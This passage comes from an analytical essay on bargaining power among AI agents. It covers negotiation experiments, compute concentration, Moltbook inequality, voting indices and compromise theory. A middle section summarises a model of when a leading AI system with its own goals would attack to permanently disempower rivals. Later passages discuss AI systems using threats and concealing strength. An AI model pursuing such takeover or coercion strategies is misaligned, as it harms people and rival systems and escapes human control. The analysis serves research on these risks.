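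The more capable models had a clearer advantage in avoiding bad contracts. When models played themselves, the weakest tier agreed to terms that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions were to reject such terms. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the top tier never did. Nearly all the failures came from two older models that don't reason at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues found similar errors in their shops, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went over its principal's budget in about 12% of cases. A principal with a weak agent may lose more from the agent's mistakes than from skilled haggling by the other side, but a simple program that checks every contract could prevent most of these mistakes.

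### Agents that ignore a strong position

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude that language models' ability to negotiate doesn't improve with better models. Their agents bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000, midway between those limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain.

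The researchers then gave one or both sides a better or worse alternative to the deal and more or less time pressure. Some models hardly responded. With GPT-4.1-mini on both sides, the median price was $232,500 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. With GPT-4o-mini, it was $225,000 in both cases. The o4-mini seller did better when its position was weak. Removing the description of the house and comparable properties affected GPT-4.1-mini's prices more than any change in bargaining position did, and the median fell to $225,000 in all six scenarios.

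Some of this is consistent with theory, since an outside option that is worse than the expected deal shouldn't affect the price. But time pressure should have changed the price, so these models were probably failing to use their bargaining position.

The claim about better models has much less support. All four models were small ones from OpenAI, and each negotiated only with itself. A better model was therefore both a better buyer and a better seller, so we can't tell from the final price whether it would get better terms from a worse model. Zhang and colleagues did find differences in how much of the surplus models win. They avoided this problem by having all 13 of their models bargain with the same simulated counterpart, whose private limits and rules of behaviour the researchers set.

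Still, more recent work supports the narrower point that agents often fail to use an advantage they have. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side cared about. These agents understood the information and used it in their reasoning early on, but they didn't reliably get better deals. It was often the informed side that made concessions without getting enough in return. Opening offers influenced the final agreement more than the parties' actual preferences did.

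Private information and a good fallback should both give an agent bargaining power, but only if the agent acts on them. An agent that always opens at the same price and concedes at the same rate will get roughly the same result whether its position is strong or weak.

### Skill, habits and position

These results make more sense if we separate an agent's skill from its habits and its position. Skill includes working out what the other side will accept and recognising a bad contract. Habits are tendencies the agent learned in training, such as splitting differences equally or giving in to polite requests. Position is the agent's fallback, patience and private information, which are the factors bargaining theory deals with. A more capable model from the same developer probably has more skill and broadly similar habits, so it tends to get the better deal. A model from another developer may be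 just as skilled but have worse habits for its role, as Qwen3-Max seems to have as a seller.

There is good evidence that training can change a model's bargaining habits without any change in its size or position. Sadab and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant tries to persuade someone, with almost no examples of refusing a request. As the holder, the model gave away 12% of its money before this training and 84% afterwards. A company that trained a sales agent this way could find that the agent was now useless at protecting a budget. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the behaviour of two agents that never lost as holders, which cut its losses from 95% to 1%.

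Training can also make a fairly small model better at bargaining over a price. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters practised negotiating as a buyer, for a reward that depended on the surplus it won and the deals it closed. It then scored 0.77 on this measure, nearly twice the score of GPT-5.4, the best of the models without this training. A model with a trillion parameters scored 0.34. The models without this training had not practised for this score, so the result shows the effect of practice, and size may still help among models with the same practice.

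Training also affects the deals an agent gets. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error raised the number of deals again but reduced their share somewhat. But in the same researchers' tournament of five frontier models, the winner had both the largest share and the most deals. It opened with an extreme price and then conceded enough to close. As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

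Instructions can shift an agent's behaviour without any training. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Over about 120,000 negotiations, agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in each, while agents with more dominant instructions claimed more value per deal. Aggressive instructions made no significant difference in Project Deal, but the competition was large enough to pick up effects too small to detect among 69 people, and its participants were refining their instructions in order to win. The benefit of warmth is also compatible with the poor results of accommodating buyers in the tournament, because an agent can be friendly and still refuse to move on price.

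It is harder to say whether models have learned a sense of fairness. In the supply-chain games, when the seller was much more patient, the buyer should in theory have got about 13% of the surplus but got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, it should have got 91% but got 71%. All nine models erred towards an equal split. They may have picked up a norm of fairness in training, or they may have failed to work out how strong their position was, and Liang and Xu can't tell which. A norm of fairness also wouldn't explain why some of the models that Shah and colleagues tested settled at the seller's minimum rather than in the middle.

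Patience still had a large effect in the supply-chain games. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer was much more patient and about 26% when the seller was. This difference of about 40 points compares with 17 points from swapping the two models' roles. However, the researchers chose an extreme gap in patience, in which a deal kept 90% of its value each round for one side and only 40% for the other.

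Liang and Xu also report that all the factors in their analysis together explained only about 15% of the variation in how agents divide the surplus. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and capability for only 8%. This is weak evidence about whether the more capable side gets a better deal, because each model played against itself and so neither side was more capable.

Patience in these games was a number in the prompt, and both agents could see it. A real principal could give its agent any number it liked. That might make the agent hold out longer, but the other side would have no reason to believe the number.

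A principal can also help its agent by staying involved. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran seven negotiation games with the same model on both sides and gave one side a simulated user to consult. That side's payout rose by 13.7% on average. A user who sent only neutral stock messages brought no gain, so the advantage came from what the user contributed. The simulated user was a recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so some agents may have been getting advice from a more capable system. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7%, an increase that could have been due to chance.

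No one has tested how a better fallback affects bargaining between agents of unequal capability. Liang and Xu varied capability and patience together, but both sides always got nothing if they failed to agree. Shah and colleagues varied the fallback, but only with the same model on both sides. Neither study can show how good a fallback a weak agent would need to do about as well as a strong one.

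Skill and habits are also hard to separate, because developers usually change both when they release a new model. To separate them, researchers could give small and large models the same training in when to refuse, then have them bargain with each other. Threats and binding commitments, which can decide a bargain in theory, would need separate experiments. The game that Sadab and colleagues used, for instance, forbids the asker from making threats.

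## Would the members of a large population of AI systems have comparable power?

The members would probably not have comparable power, although this depends on what counts as a member and which source of power one measures. The best models from the leading developers are close in capability, and the lead changes often. Computing power is spread much less evenly, and so is the number of copies each owner can run. Most negotiation experiments pair two agents, so they can't show how power would be distributed among thousands.

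### What counts as a member

In early 2026, Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz, which had found the site's database open to anyone, counts 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The agents presumably ran on models from a few dozen developers at most. The size of Moltbook's population therefore depends on whether one counts agents, owners or developers.

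The right unit depends on whose goals the agents follow, as with the two copies on opposite sides of a sale. All the agents that act for one owner are normally one party, even when they run on different models. Among AI systems with goals of their own, even two different models from the same developer might be one party, if their training gave them the same goals. (Whether each copy should get a vote is a separate question.)

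Even an accurate count of the parties is a poor guide when some are much stronger than others. The effective number of parties corrects for this by dividing one by the sum of the squared power shares. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the effective number is about 3.3.

| Population | Parties | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
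| Four parties with 25% each | 4 | 4 |
| Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 4 | 3.3 |
| The same, but the parties with 40% and 20% act as one | 3 | 2.2 |
| A thousand equal agents, 900 of which act as one bloc | 101 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the bloc has 90% of the power, and the hundred independent agents add almost nothing to the sum of squares.

The largest share, s, is enough to bound the effective number. The sum of squares is at least s², and it is at most s because no share is larger than s. The effective number therefore lies between 1/s and 1/s². If one party has half the power, the effective number is between 2 and 4, even if a million others divide the rest.

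The formula only works if power comes in shares of a single total, as computing power does. Patience and the ability to make credible threats don't come in such shares. Shares of computing power also aren't the same as bargaining weights. In the earlier cluster example, C had no usable hardware of its own but still got 20 of the 100 units, because most of the cluster couldn't run without C.

### How close the best models are

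Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

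Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Still, anyone with the hardware can run a model about as good as the best one of four months ago, even without a connection to a leading developer.

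This is roughly what one would expect if techniques spread quickly. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and rivals can study a product as soon as it is on sale. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them is close behind the leader.

The index is limited evidence of parity. It ranks models that outsiders can test, and a developer may have a better one that it hasn't released. Even a small gap in capability can cost the weaker side money, as the price differences between agents in Project Deal suggest. The figures on leads are for models, not developers, so some of the changes at the top may be a developer's new model passing its own older one.

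What a leader can do while it leads also matters. Suppose ten developers take turns leading, and the leader has 91% of the power while the others have 1% each. At any time, the effective number of parties is 1.2. Over ten equal turns, each developer averages 10% of the power, which gives an effective number of 10. This average is reassuring only if no developer can use its turn to make a permanent change.

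### Computing power and copies

Two parties can have equally good models but very unequal resources. If a start-up with 80 chips and a developer with a million run the same open-weight model, the developer can run 12,500 times as many copies. The extra copies don't add parties, but they can do far more work, which others would lose if the developer withdrew them.

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though the estimate doesn't cover every chip. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's holdings at around 25% of the computing power sold since 2022.

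These two figures set an upper limit on the effective number of owners. If Google has 25%, the other four have 46% between them. The sum of the squared shares is smallest if those four have equal shares and countless tiny owners hold the remaining 29%. That minimum is about 0.115, so the effective number of owners is below 9.

Owning chips is different from deciding what runs on them. Epoch AI points out that Google's chips serve its own AI developers, its other businesses and its cloud customers. A cloud company that rents chips to a thousand firms doesn't choose those firms' goals, but it sets the price and can decline to renew a contract. This gives it some bargaining power over any customer that can't easily switch providers.

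The leading developers look more equal when compared by the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic had significantly fewer, but probably still more than a million. Proportionally, the gap between these two companies is tiny compared with the gap between either and the start-up with 80 chips.

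There seems to be no public count of how many copies each developer runs. A developer's chip count is only a rough guide, because the number of copies also depends on the size of the model, how long each copy reasons and how much hardware is used for training. Ownership of chips will matter more if they become scarce, because whoever controls them will also control whose copies run. *The Epoch Brief* describes an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which demand for models' output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

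### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three dimensions of possible inequality for agents that act for people and organisations: availability, quality and quantity.

Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. The agent has to be on sale and legal where they live, and they need the infrastructure to run it. They also have to be able to afford it, know how to use it, and speak a language it handles well. Besides a model, a working agent needs software that connects the model to tools and guides it through a task, and only a few providers offer good versions of this software.

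An agent's quality includes the intelligence of its underlying model, its speed, reliability and access to tools, and its disposition, meaning how it tends to behave. An agent can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. Qwen3-Max, for example, was about as competent as its rivals in the supply-chain games but gave in too easily as a seller. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and access to tools to matter most for inequality, since an agent without tools can give advice but can't act on it. Access to tools depends largely on cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions, so even an agent built on the best model is little use for making payments if no bank gives it access.

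Quantity is the number of agents someone can run, and it can partly make up for low quality. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that several limited agents may outperform a single more advanced agent, particularly when they use different models, prompts or tools. When the agents are very similar, their work overlaps and the benefit of adding more may fall sharply. So the developer with 12,500 times as many copies as the start-up won't be 12,500 times better at solving a single hard problem. Overlap matters less when the copies do separate jobs, such as negotiating with different sellers.

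The same customer can have an advantage in both quality and quantity, because a customer who can pay for the best model can often pay for many copies of it. But agents can also make power more equal. If AI prices keep falling, a small firm could run operations that used to need a large staff, and consumers could have agents that compare prices and negotiate for them.

Sharp and colleagues think the likely result is broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. That seems plausible, though their argument is mostly conceptual, and they acknowledge that automated negotiation and large-scale delegation are still largely unmeasured. They also suggest that a "good-enough" agent may suit most everyday purposes. This is more convincing for filling in a form than for bargaining, where whether an agent is good enough depends on the other side's agent. If everyone's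 agent improves but one firm's improves more, the others may get worse terms than before.

### Could a leader pull away?

Leads between AI developers have been short, but they could grow because AI systems can help build their successors. Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B. A's model speeds up its research by 50%, and B's slightly weaker model speeds up its research by 25%. Over the next year, A makes 18 months of progress at the old pace and B makes 15, so the gap grows from four months' worth of progress to seven. If A's advantage in research speed then grows, the gap will widen faster.

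B can avoid this if it can copy A's methods or pay to use A's model in its own research. A might therefore gain more by keeping its best model to itself than by selling access. Sharp and colleagues describe a similar loop for data, in which better agents attract more users, whose data improves the agents further.

A leader could also try to stop its rivals from catching up. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful AI system with goals of its own would end up as the only one. Their basic model has a leader and one rival, and depends on three lengths of time:

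- Lag time is how far the rival is behind the leader.
- Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself.

The leader wins if its attack time is shorter than the sum of the lag time and the defence time. The time a system takes to become capable of attack or defence does not affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

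If the lag is around 60 days, an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3, the leader almost certainly wins. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, its chance is about 0.3%. (Both results allow for a few days of uncertainty.)

A lead that looks short in the market may be long enough for an attack. Open-weight models trail by four months, which would be long enough if an attack took a week. If it took a year, a rival four months behind would be safe as long as it could build its defences in less than eight months. Nobody knows how long attack and defence would take for such systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect defence to take longer, mainly because of cyberattacks, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. With enough investment, though, the defender may find nearly all the flaws, and the advantage can shift to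 defence.

A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack is worth 55 because nobody would retaliate, a chance of about 11% is enough. The prospect of sanctions or retaliation can therefore protect weaker systems even if they couldn't stop an attack.

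An attack is less attractive to the leading system when it has more rivals, because it has to defeat all of them to end up alone. If it has an independent 90% chance against each, it has a 66% chance of defeating four rivals but only a 59% chance of defeating five. A system that isn't sure it is the leader has a further reason to work on defence, because another system may already be preparing an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that several systems are more likely to survive when there are more of them and when they are uncertain which system is ahead. The argument is weaker if the rivals have similar defences. If they all run software with the same flaw, defeating ten may be little harder than defeating one.

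Even if several systems survive, their power may be very unequal. If one has 95% of the power and another has 5%, the effective number of parties is 1.1. A leader that could destroy the others but decides not to can still use that ability as a threat whenever they bargain.

### What researchers measured on Moltbook

Moltbook, a site that opened in late January 2026, offers a rare chance to observe a large population of AI agents. The agents post, comment and vote in communities on different topics, as people do on Reddit. Researchers measured the site's inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one party has nearly everything.

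*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for posts and comments among the 6,159 agents active in Moltbook's first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) examined who received replies. In its snapshot from 2 February, the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

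Votes were even more concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered the first twelve days and found a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for posts but 0.99 for upvotes. The top 1% of accounts got 97% of the upvotes.

A population can have a high Gini coefficient and still have many effective parties, because a large number of inactive accounts is enough to make the coefficient high. If 16% of Holtz's 6,159 agents had produced everything in equal amounts, the coefficient would have been 0.84, but the effective number of agents would still have been nearly a thousand.

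Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments over fourteen days, which puts the effective number of commenters below 40. The accounts acted within less than a second of each other, which suggests a single operator. If they count as one party, the effective number falls below 10. When the platform intervened, the four accounts' share dropped to 0.5%, so the people running the site evidently had much more power over the conversation than its busiest participants.

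Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for agents with lasting influence and found none. They mapped who replied to whom each day and ranked agents with PageRank, which scores an agent higher when other high-scoring agents reply to it. The top agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days, and the few agents that stood out changed from day to day. This is compatible with the inequality found by Holtz and by Hou and Ji, since both of those studies used data from the site's first week.

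Upvotes stayed concentrated for longer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) followed the site for 40 days and found a Gini coefficient of 0.94 for karma, the site's reputation score. But a score that builds up over time may mainly reflect past attention. In Price and colleagues' data, the earliest quarter of posting accounts averaged 1,692 upvotes and the latest quarter 1.9. The early accounts had more time to collect votes, and they may also have had more skilled operators or promotion from the site.

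A hierarchy also formed among about 1,200 OpenAI agents in July 2026.

Attention is a weak proxy for power. Popularity doesn't give a Moltbook agent control over anything that others need, or the ability to make them worse off by withholding its cooperation. A popular agent doesn't seem to influence others much either. Li, Li and Zhou found that agents' later posts didn't move closer to the posts they had commented on, or to their own earlier posts that had received the most votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 97.3% of comments got no upvotes, so for most comments there was hardly any attention to measure.

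The instruction files that the agents downloaded from the site and followed at regular intervals did change their behaviour. When the operators added hard limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, behaviour changed immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step in the agents' checklist. Whoever wrote the checklist had a kind of power that the vote counts don't measure.

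The influence of the agents' owners makes the results harder still to interpret. *The Moltbook Illusion* estimates this influence from the timing of posts. An agent on an automatic schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while prompting by a person makes the intervals irregular. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The method is rough, because an owner can schedule promotional posts and a technical fault can disrupt an autonomous agent's timing. People could also post directly while pretending to be agents, as Wiz discovered, and Fortune (2026) reports that the site had no check to tell real AI from simple scripts. A highly ranked account may therefore owe its position to a capable model, a determined owner or a person typing. Hou and Ji call Moltbook a hybrid of humans and AI for this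 reason, and its rankings can't show how power would be distributed among AI systems that pursued goals of their own.

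## How does concentrated power change the collective outcome?

Concentrated power usually moves the outcome towards what the strongest party wants, but how far it moves depends on the rule for combining preferences. A party with half the power gets half the resources under one rule and all of them under another.

Suppose again that A, B and C divide 100 units of computing power. This time none can run anything alone, so every fallback is zero. The table compares three nearly identical distributions of bargaining power. A party's power share is its bargaining weight in a product or a sum, and its number of votes in a ballot. A proposal needs 51 of the 100 votes to pass.

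| Rule | Power 49/30/21 | Power 50/30/20 | Power 51/29/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted product of gains, linear utilities (units) | 49, 30, 21 | 50, 30, 20 | 51, 29, 20 |
| Weighted sum, linear utilities (units) | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Weighted sum, logarithmic utilities (units) | 49, 30, 21 | 50, 30, 20 | 51, 29, 20 |
| Vote with a quota of 51 (share of voting power) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 0, 0 |

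The weighted product is the Nash solution with unequal weights. In the middle column it is a^0.5 × b^0.3 × c^0.2, and its logarithm is 0.5 log a + 0.3 log b + 0.2 log c. Giving A slightly more raises the logarithm at a rate of 0.5/a, and giving B slightly more raises it at 0.3/b. These rates are equal at the maximum, since otherwise moving units from one party to the other would raise the product. The units are therefore proportional to the weights, and each extra point of power brings A one extra unit.

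Maximizing the weighted sum of linear utilities gives every unit to A, as in the earlier example where A's utility counted twice. The same would happen with weights of 34, 33 and 33, because whoever has the largest weight gets everything. B and C would also get nothing without an agreement, so accepting leaves them no worse off.

### Votes and voting power

Under the vote, A's power jumps from a third of the total to two thirds and then to all of it as its share rises from 49% to 51%. With 49 votes, A needs an ally just as much as C does with 21, because any two of the three parties can pass a proposal. Napel (2017) makes the same point in *Voting Power* about a council with votes of 48%, 37% and 15%.

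The figures in the last row are values of the Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954 in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Imagine that the parties declare their support for a proposal one after another. The party whose votes first bring the total up to the quota is pivotal. A party's index is the fraction of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal. With 50, 30 and 20 votes, the six orderings are:

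- A, B, C: B is pivotal, because it raises the total from 50 to 80.
- A, C, B: C is pivotal, because it raises the total from 50 to 70.
- B, A, C: A is pivotal.
- B, C, A: A is pivotal, because B and C have only 50 votes between them.
- C, A, B: A is pivotal.
- C, B, A: A is pivotal.

A is pivotal in four of the six orderings, B in one and C in one. The order matters because the strongest supporters are likely to join first. The pivotal party is then the least enthusiastic one whose votes are still needed, so it is in a good position to demand changes to the proposal.

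A party's Banzhaf index, also called the Penrose–Banzhaf index, is the fraction of combinations of the other parties, regardless of order, that would fail without that party's votes and pass with them. In the middle case, A can tip three of the four combinations (B alone, C alone, and B and C together), while B and C can each tip one of four. The index is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for each of the others. The values don't have to add up to 1, because each is the probability that the party's vote decides the result if every other party votes by tossing a coin.

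Neither index predicts how many units each party gets. For votes on how to divide something, Napel recommends the nucleolus. This is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. A group's complaint is what it could win by passing its own proposal minus what it gets under the division. The nucleolus gives each party a third of the units when the votes are split 49, 30 and 21, but gives A everything when they are split 50, 30 and 20. In the second case, nothing can pass without A, and A needs only one ally, so B and C can underbid each other. If B asks for ten units in return for its support, C can ask for five.

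B and C could prevent this by agreeing to vote together. They would then have 50 votes, and A couldn't pass anything without them. Two AI systems that can make such an agreement and verify that both keep it may gain more from it than from a few extra votes.

The indices also don't account for what the parties want. If B and C have opposite goals and never vote the same way, A decides every ballot even with 49 votes. Napel therefore treats the indices as a way to assess voting rules before anyone knows what the votes will be about, and warns that they may not help much in predicting a particular decision.

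Raising the quota can help the weaker parties, but not always all of them. Suppose A, B and C have 51, 29 and 20 votes. At a quota of 51, A can pass any proposal alone. At 60, A needs one of the others, and its Shapley–Shubik index falls to 2/3. At 75, A and B must agree, and C's vote never affects the result. Above 80, all three must agree, so each has a veto and a third of the voting power.

In very large bodies, voting power tends to become proportional to votes, provided that each voter's share becomes negligible and the mix of voters stays regular. A population with one large voter doesn't meet the first condition. Suppose one AI system has 20% of the votes and 800 others have 0.1% each. If the small systems vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no, about 400 of them support any given proposal, which gives it about 40% of the votes. The large system's 20% then nearly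 always decides whether the proposal passes, so its Banzhaf index is almost 1.

The large system's Shapley–Shubik index is only about 1/4. In a random ordering, it is pivotal only if roughly 300 to 500 of the 800 small systems join before it. The two indices differ so much because coin tosses almost always produce a close vote among the small systems, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives equal weight to every level of support among them, from almost none to almost all. If most of the small systems run on the same few models, they will often agree, and the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Agreement among small systems can therefore limit the power of a large system that lacks a majority.

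### When diminishing returns protect the weak

The weighted sum gives the weaker parties a share if each party's utility is the logarithm of its units. Doubling a party's units then adds the same amount to its utility, whether it had 1 unit or 40. The weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the weighted product, so both rules produce the same proportional split.

The weak parties benefit because A's large weight counts for less as A's holdings grow. How much they benefit depends on how quickly returns diminish. If utility is the square root of the units, returns diminish more slowly than with logarithmic utility, and power shares of 50, 30 and 20 give a split of 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 units. If utility is minus one divided by the units, returns diminish faster and the split is 41.5, 32.2 and 26.3, so the party with half the power gets less than half the units even though the rule gives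 its utility the greatest weight.

This protection disappears if the strongest party doesn't have diminishing returns. Suppose A's utility is still its number of units, while B's and C's utilities are logarithmic. The weighted sum then gives A 99 units, B 0.6 and C 0.4, though the exact figures depend on the scales of the utilities. An AI system that needs a certain amount of computing power to finish a task will have little use for more. One whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible can always use more, so it would matter a great deal to everyone else whether such a system was the strongest party.

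Under the Nash product, by contrast, diminishing returns hurt a party when the other side doesn't have them. In the earlier two-party example, B's caution lowered its share. Diminishing returns can therefore help or hurt a weak party, depending on the rule and on whether the strong party has them too.

### Compromises that follow the chance of winning

When no rule sets the weights, *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) suggests that they come from each side's chance of winning a fight for total control. Tomasik considers factions racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most things humans can, so that the winner can impose its values on the future. Like the earlier models of threats, the argument fits AI systems with their own goals better than agents acting for firms.

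In one of his examples, two factions have equal chances of winning a fight. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them. Animal welfarists want to end this suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, each expects 50 from a fight. But the welfarists could concentrate on the animals that the ecologists care least about, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Each side might value this compromise at 60.

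If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight, they will refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them, and the welfarists will refuse any deal worth less than 20. For illustration, Tomasik assumes that when the welfarists get w, the ecologists can get at most 100 − w²/100. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, (w − 20) × (100 − w²/100 − 80), which gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89. Both do better than they would by fighting, but the stronger side gets much more of what it wants.

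Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". Power affects the compromise because it determines what each party can expect from fighting, but the parties' shares match their chances of winning exactly only in a special case. Suppose A, B and C have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of winning all 100 units, fighting costs nothing and utilities are linear. A then won't accept fewer than 50 units, B fewer than 30 or C fewer than 20. These minimums add up to 100, so this is the only split all three will accept, and none of them gains by avoiding the fight.

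If fighting would destroy some of the units, the parties can gain from a deal, and their chances of winning don't determine how they share that gain. If a fight would destroy half the units, the fallbacks drop to 25, 15 and 10. The Nash solution with equal weights then divides the other 50 units equally, giving A, B and C about 41.7, 31.7 and 26.7. If a fight would destroy everything, each gets a third. The more destructive a fight would be, the less strength matters, as long as everyone would suffer from it.

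When fighting would hurt one party less than the other, that party can bargain for a larger share. Suppose only A and B are dividing 100 units, and A has a 70% chance of winning them all in a fight. If A would lose 2 units by fighting and B would lose 10, whoever wins, then A can expect 68 units from a fight and B can expect 20. If they settle instead and split the remaining 12 units equally, A gets 74 and B gets 26, so A gets more than the 70 units its chance of winning would suggest.

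A weak party can also have something to offer that is unrelated to fighting. Tomasik imagines one AI system that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. Dividing the resources by power gives the first two thirds and the second one third. But suppose the second discovers how to make staples with room for paperclips inside. It can now offer to produce some paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources, which leaves both systems better off. Tomasik calls this bargaining leverage and distinguishes it from power. Here it counts as another source of bargaining power, which a ranking by military or computing strength would not include.

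Attitude to risk also matters, because a compromise replaces a gamble with a certain share. If the utilities of A, B and C are the square roots of their units, A would accept a sure 25 units in place of a 50% chance of all 100. B would settle for 9 units and C for 4, which leaves 62 units for the parties to share. Tomasik mentions people who want just one immortal copy of themselves and would give up nearly any chance of controlling the universe to guarantee it. He also considers agents with increasing returns. If utility is the square of the units, A will refuse fewer than 71 units, B fewer than 55 and C fewer than 45. They can't all get that much, so they fight. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but nobody has established how common they would be among advanced AI systems.

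#### Uncertainty about strength

So far the parties have agreed on their chances of winning. Suppose instead that A and B each believe they have a 70% chance, and that a fight would cost each of them 10 units. Neither will accept fewer than 60 units, so they can't make a deal, although both would be better off with 50 than with a fight between equals. In general, the parties can make a deal only if their estimates add up to no more than 100% plus the combined cost of fighting, measured as a percentage of what is at stake. Here the estimates add up to 140%, and the limit is 120%.

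Tomasik asks why two evenly matched bull seals fight over a harem of 100 cows when they could take 50 each. Two of his guesses are that estimating the odds is harder than fighting to find out, and that each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. AI systems might do better, since they could run simulated contests or let a neutral system inspect them both. But they would still have reason to hide unreleased models and planned cyberattacks, so they may be least able to agree on their relative strength when that strength depends on surprise.

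#### Power that grows after the agreement

Tomasik counts a party's potential for growth as part of its power. He says he wouldn't make early compromises on behalf of the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering unless the movement got large concessions in return, because it is small now but could become much stronger. He compares this to a startup deciding whether to sell. Waiting can also go wrong, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

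An expected growth in one party's strength can make a deal impossible, even if everyone agrees on how strong the parties are and will be. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide each year for ten years. A has a 70% chance of winning a fight this year but a 40% chance from next year on. Each side loses 10 units in a fight, and the winner keeps everything for the remaining years.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 10 = 690 units. If it waits, B will be able to demand at least 0.6 × 900 − 10 = 530 of the 900 units that remain after the first year. That leaves A with at most 370. Even if B gives A all of this year's 100 units, A gets at most 470, so it does better to fight now.

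Both would prefer a binding agreement to split the units 70 to 30 every year. That would give A 700 and B 300, compared with 690 and 290 from a fight. But B will be stronger next year and could then get much more by threatening to fight, so it can't credibly promise to keep to the agreement. A generous offer now can't solve this if too much of the value lies in the future.

AI systems could face this problem more often than states or firms do, because the ranking of the best models can change within weeks. They may also be better able to solve it, for example by building the agreement into their successors. Tomasik is cautious about whether such deals would last. He notes that the trades he describes need robust ways to make and maintain compromises, which are hard to find in the "wild west" of AI development.

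### Coalitions

Tomasik also points out that a compromise among more than two parties can fail even if every party prefers it to fighting alone, because some of them might leave together. When A, B and C vote on how to divide the 100 units, with 49, 30 and 21 votes, every division is open to such a defection. If B and C take 50 each, A can offer C 60 and keep 40 for itself. B can then outbid A, and so on. To be safe from every pair, a division would have to give each pair all 100 units, which is impossible.

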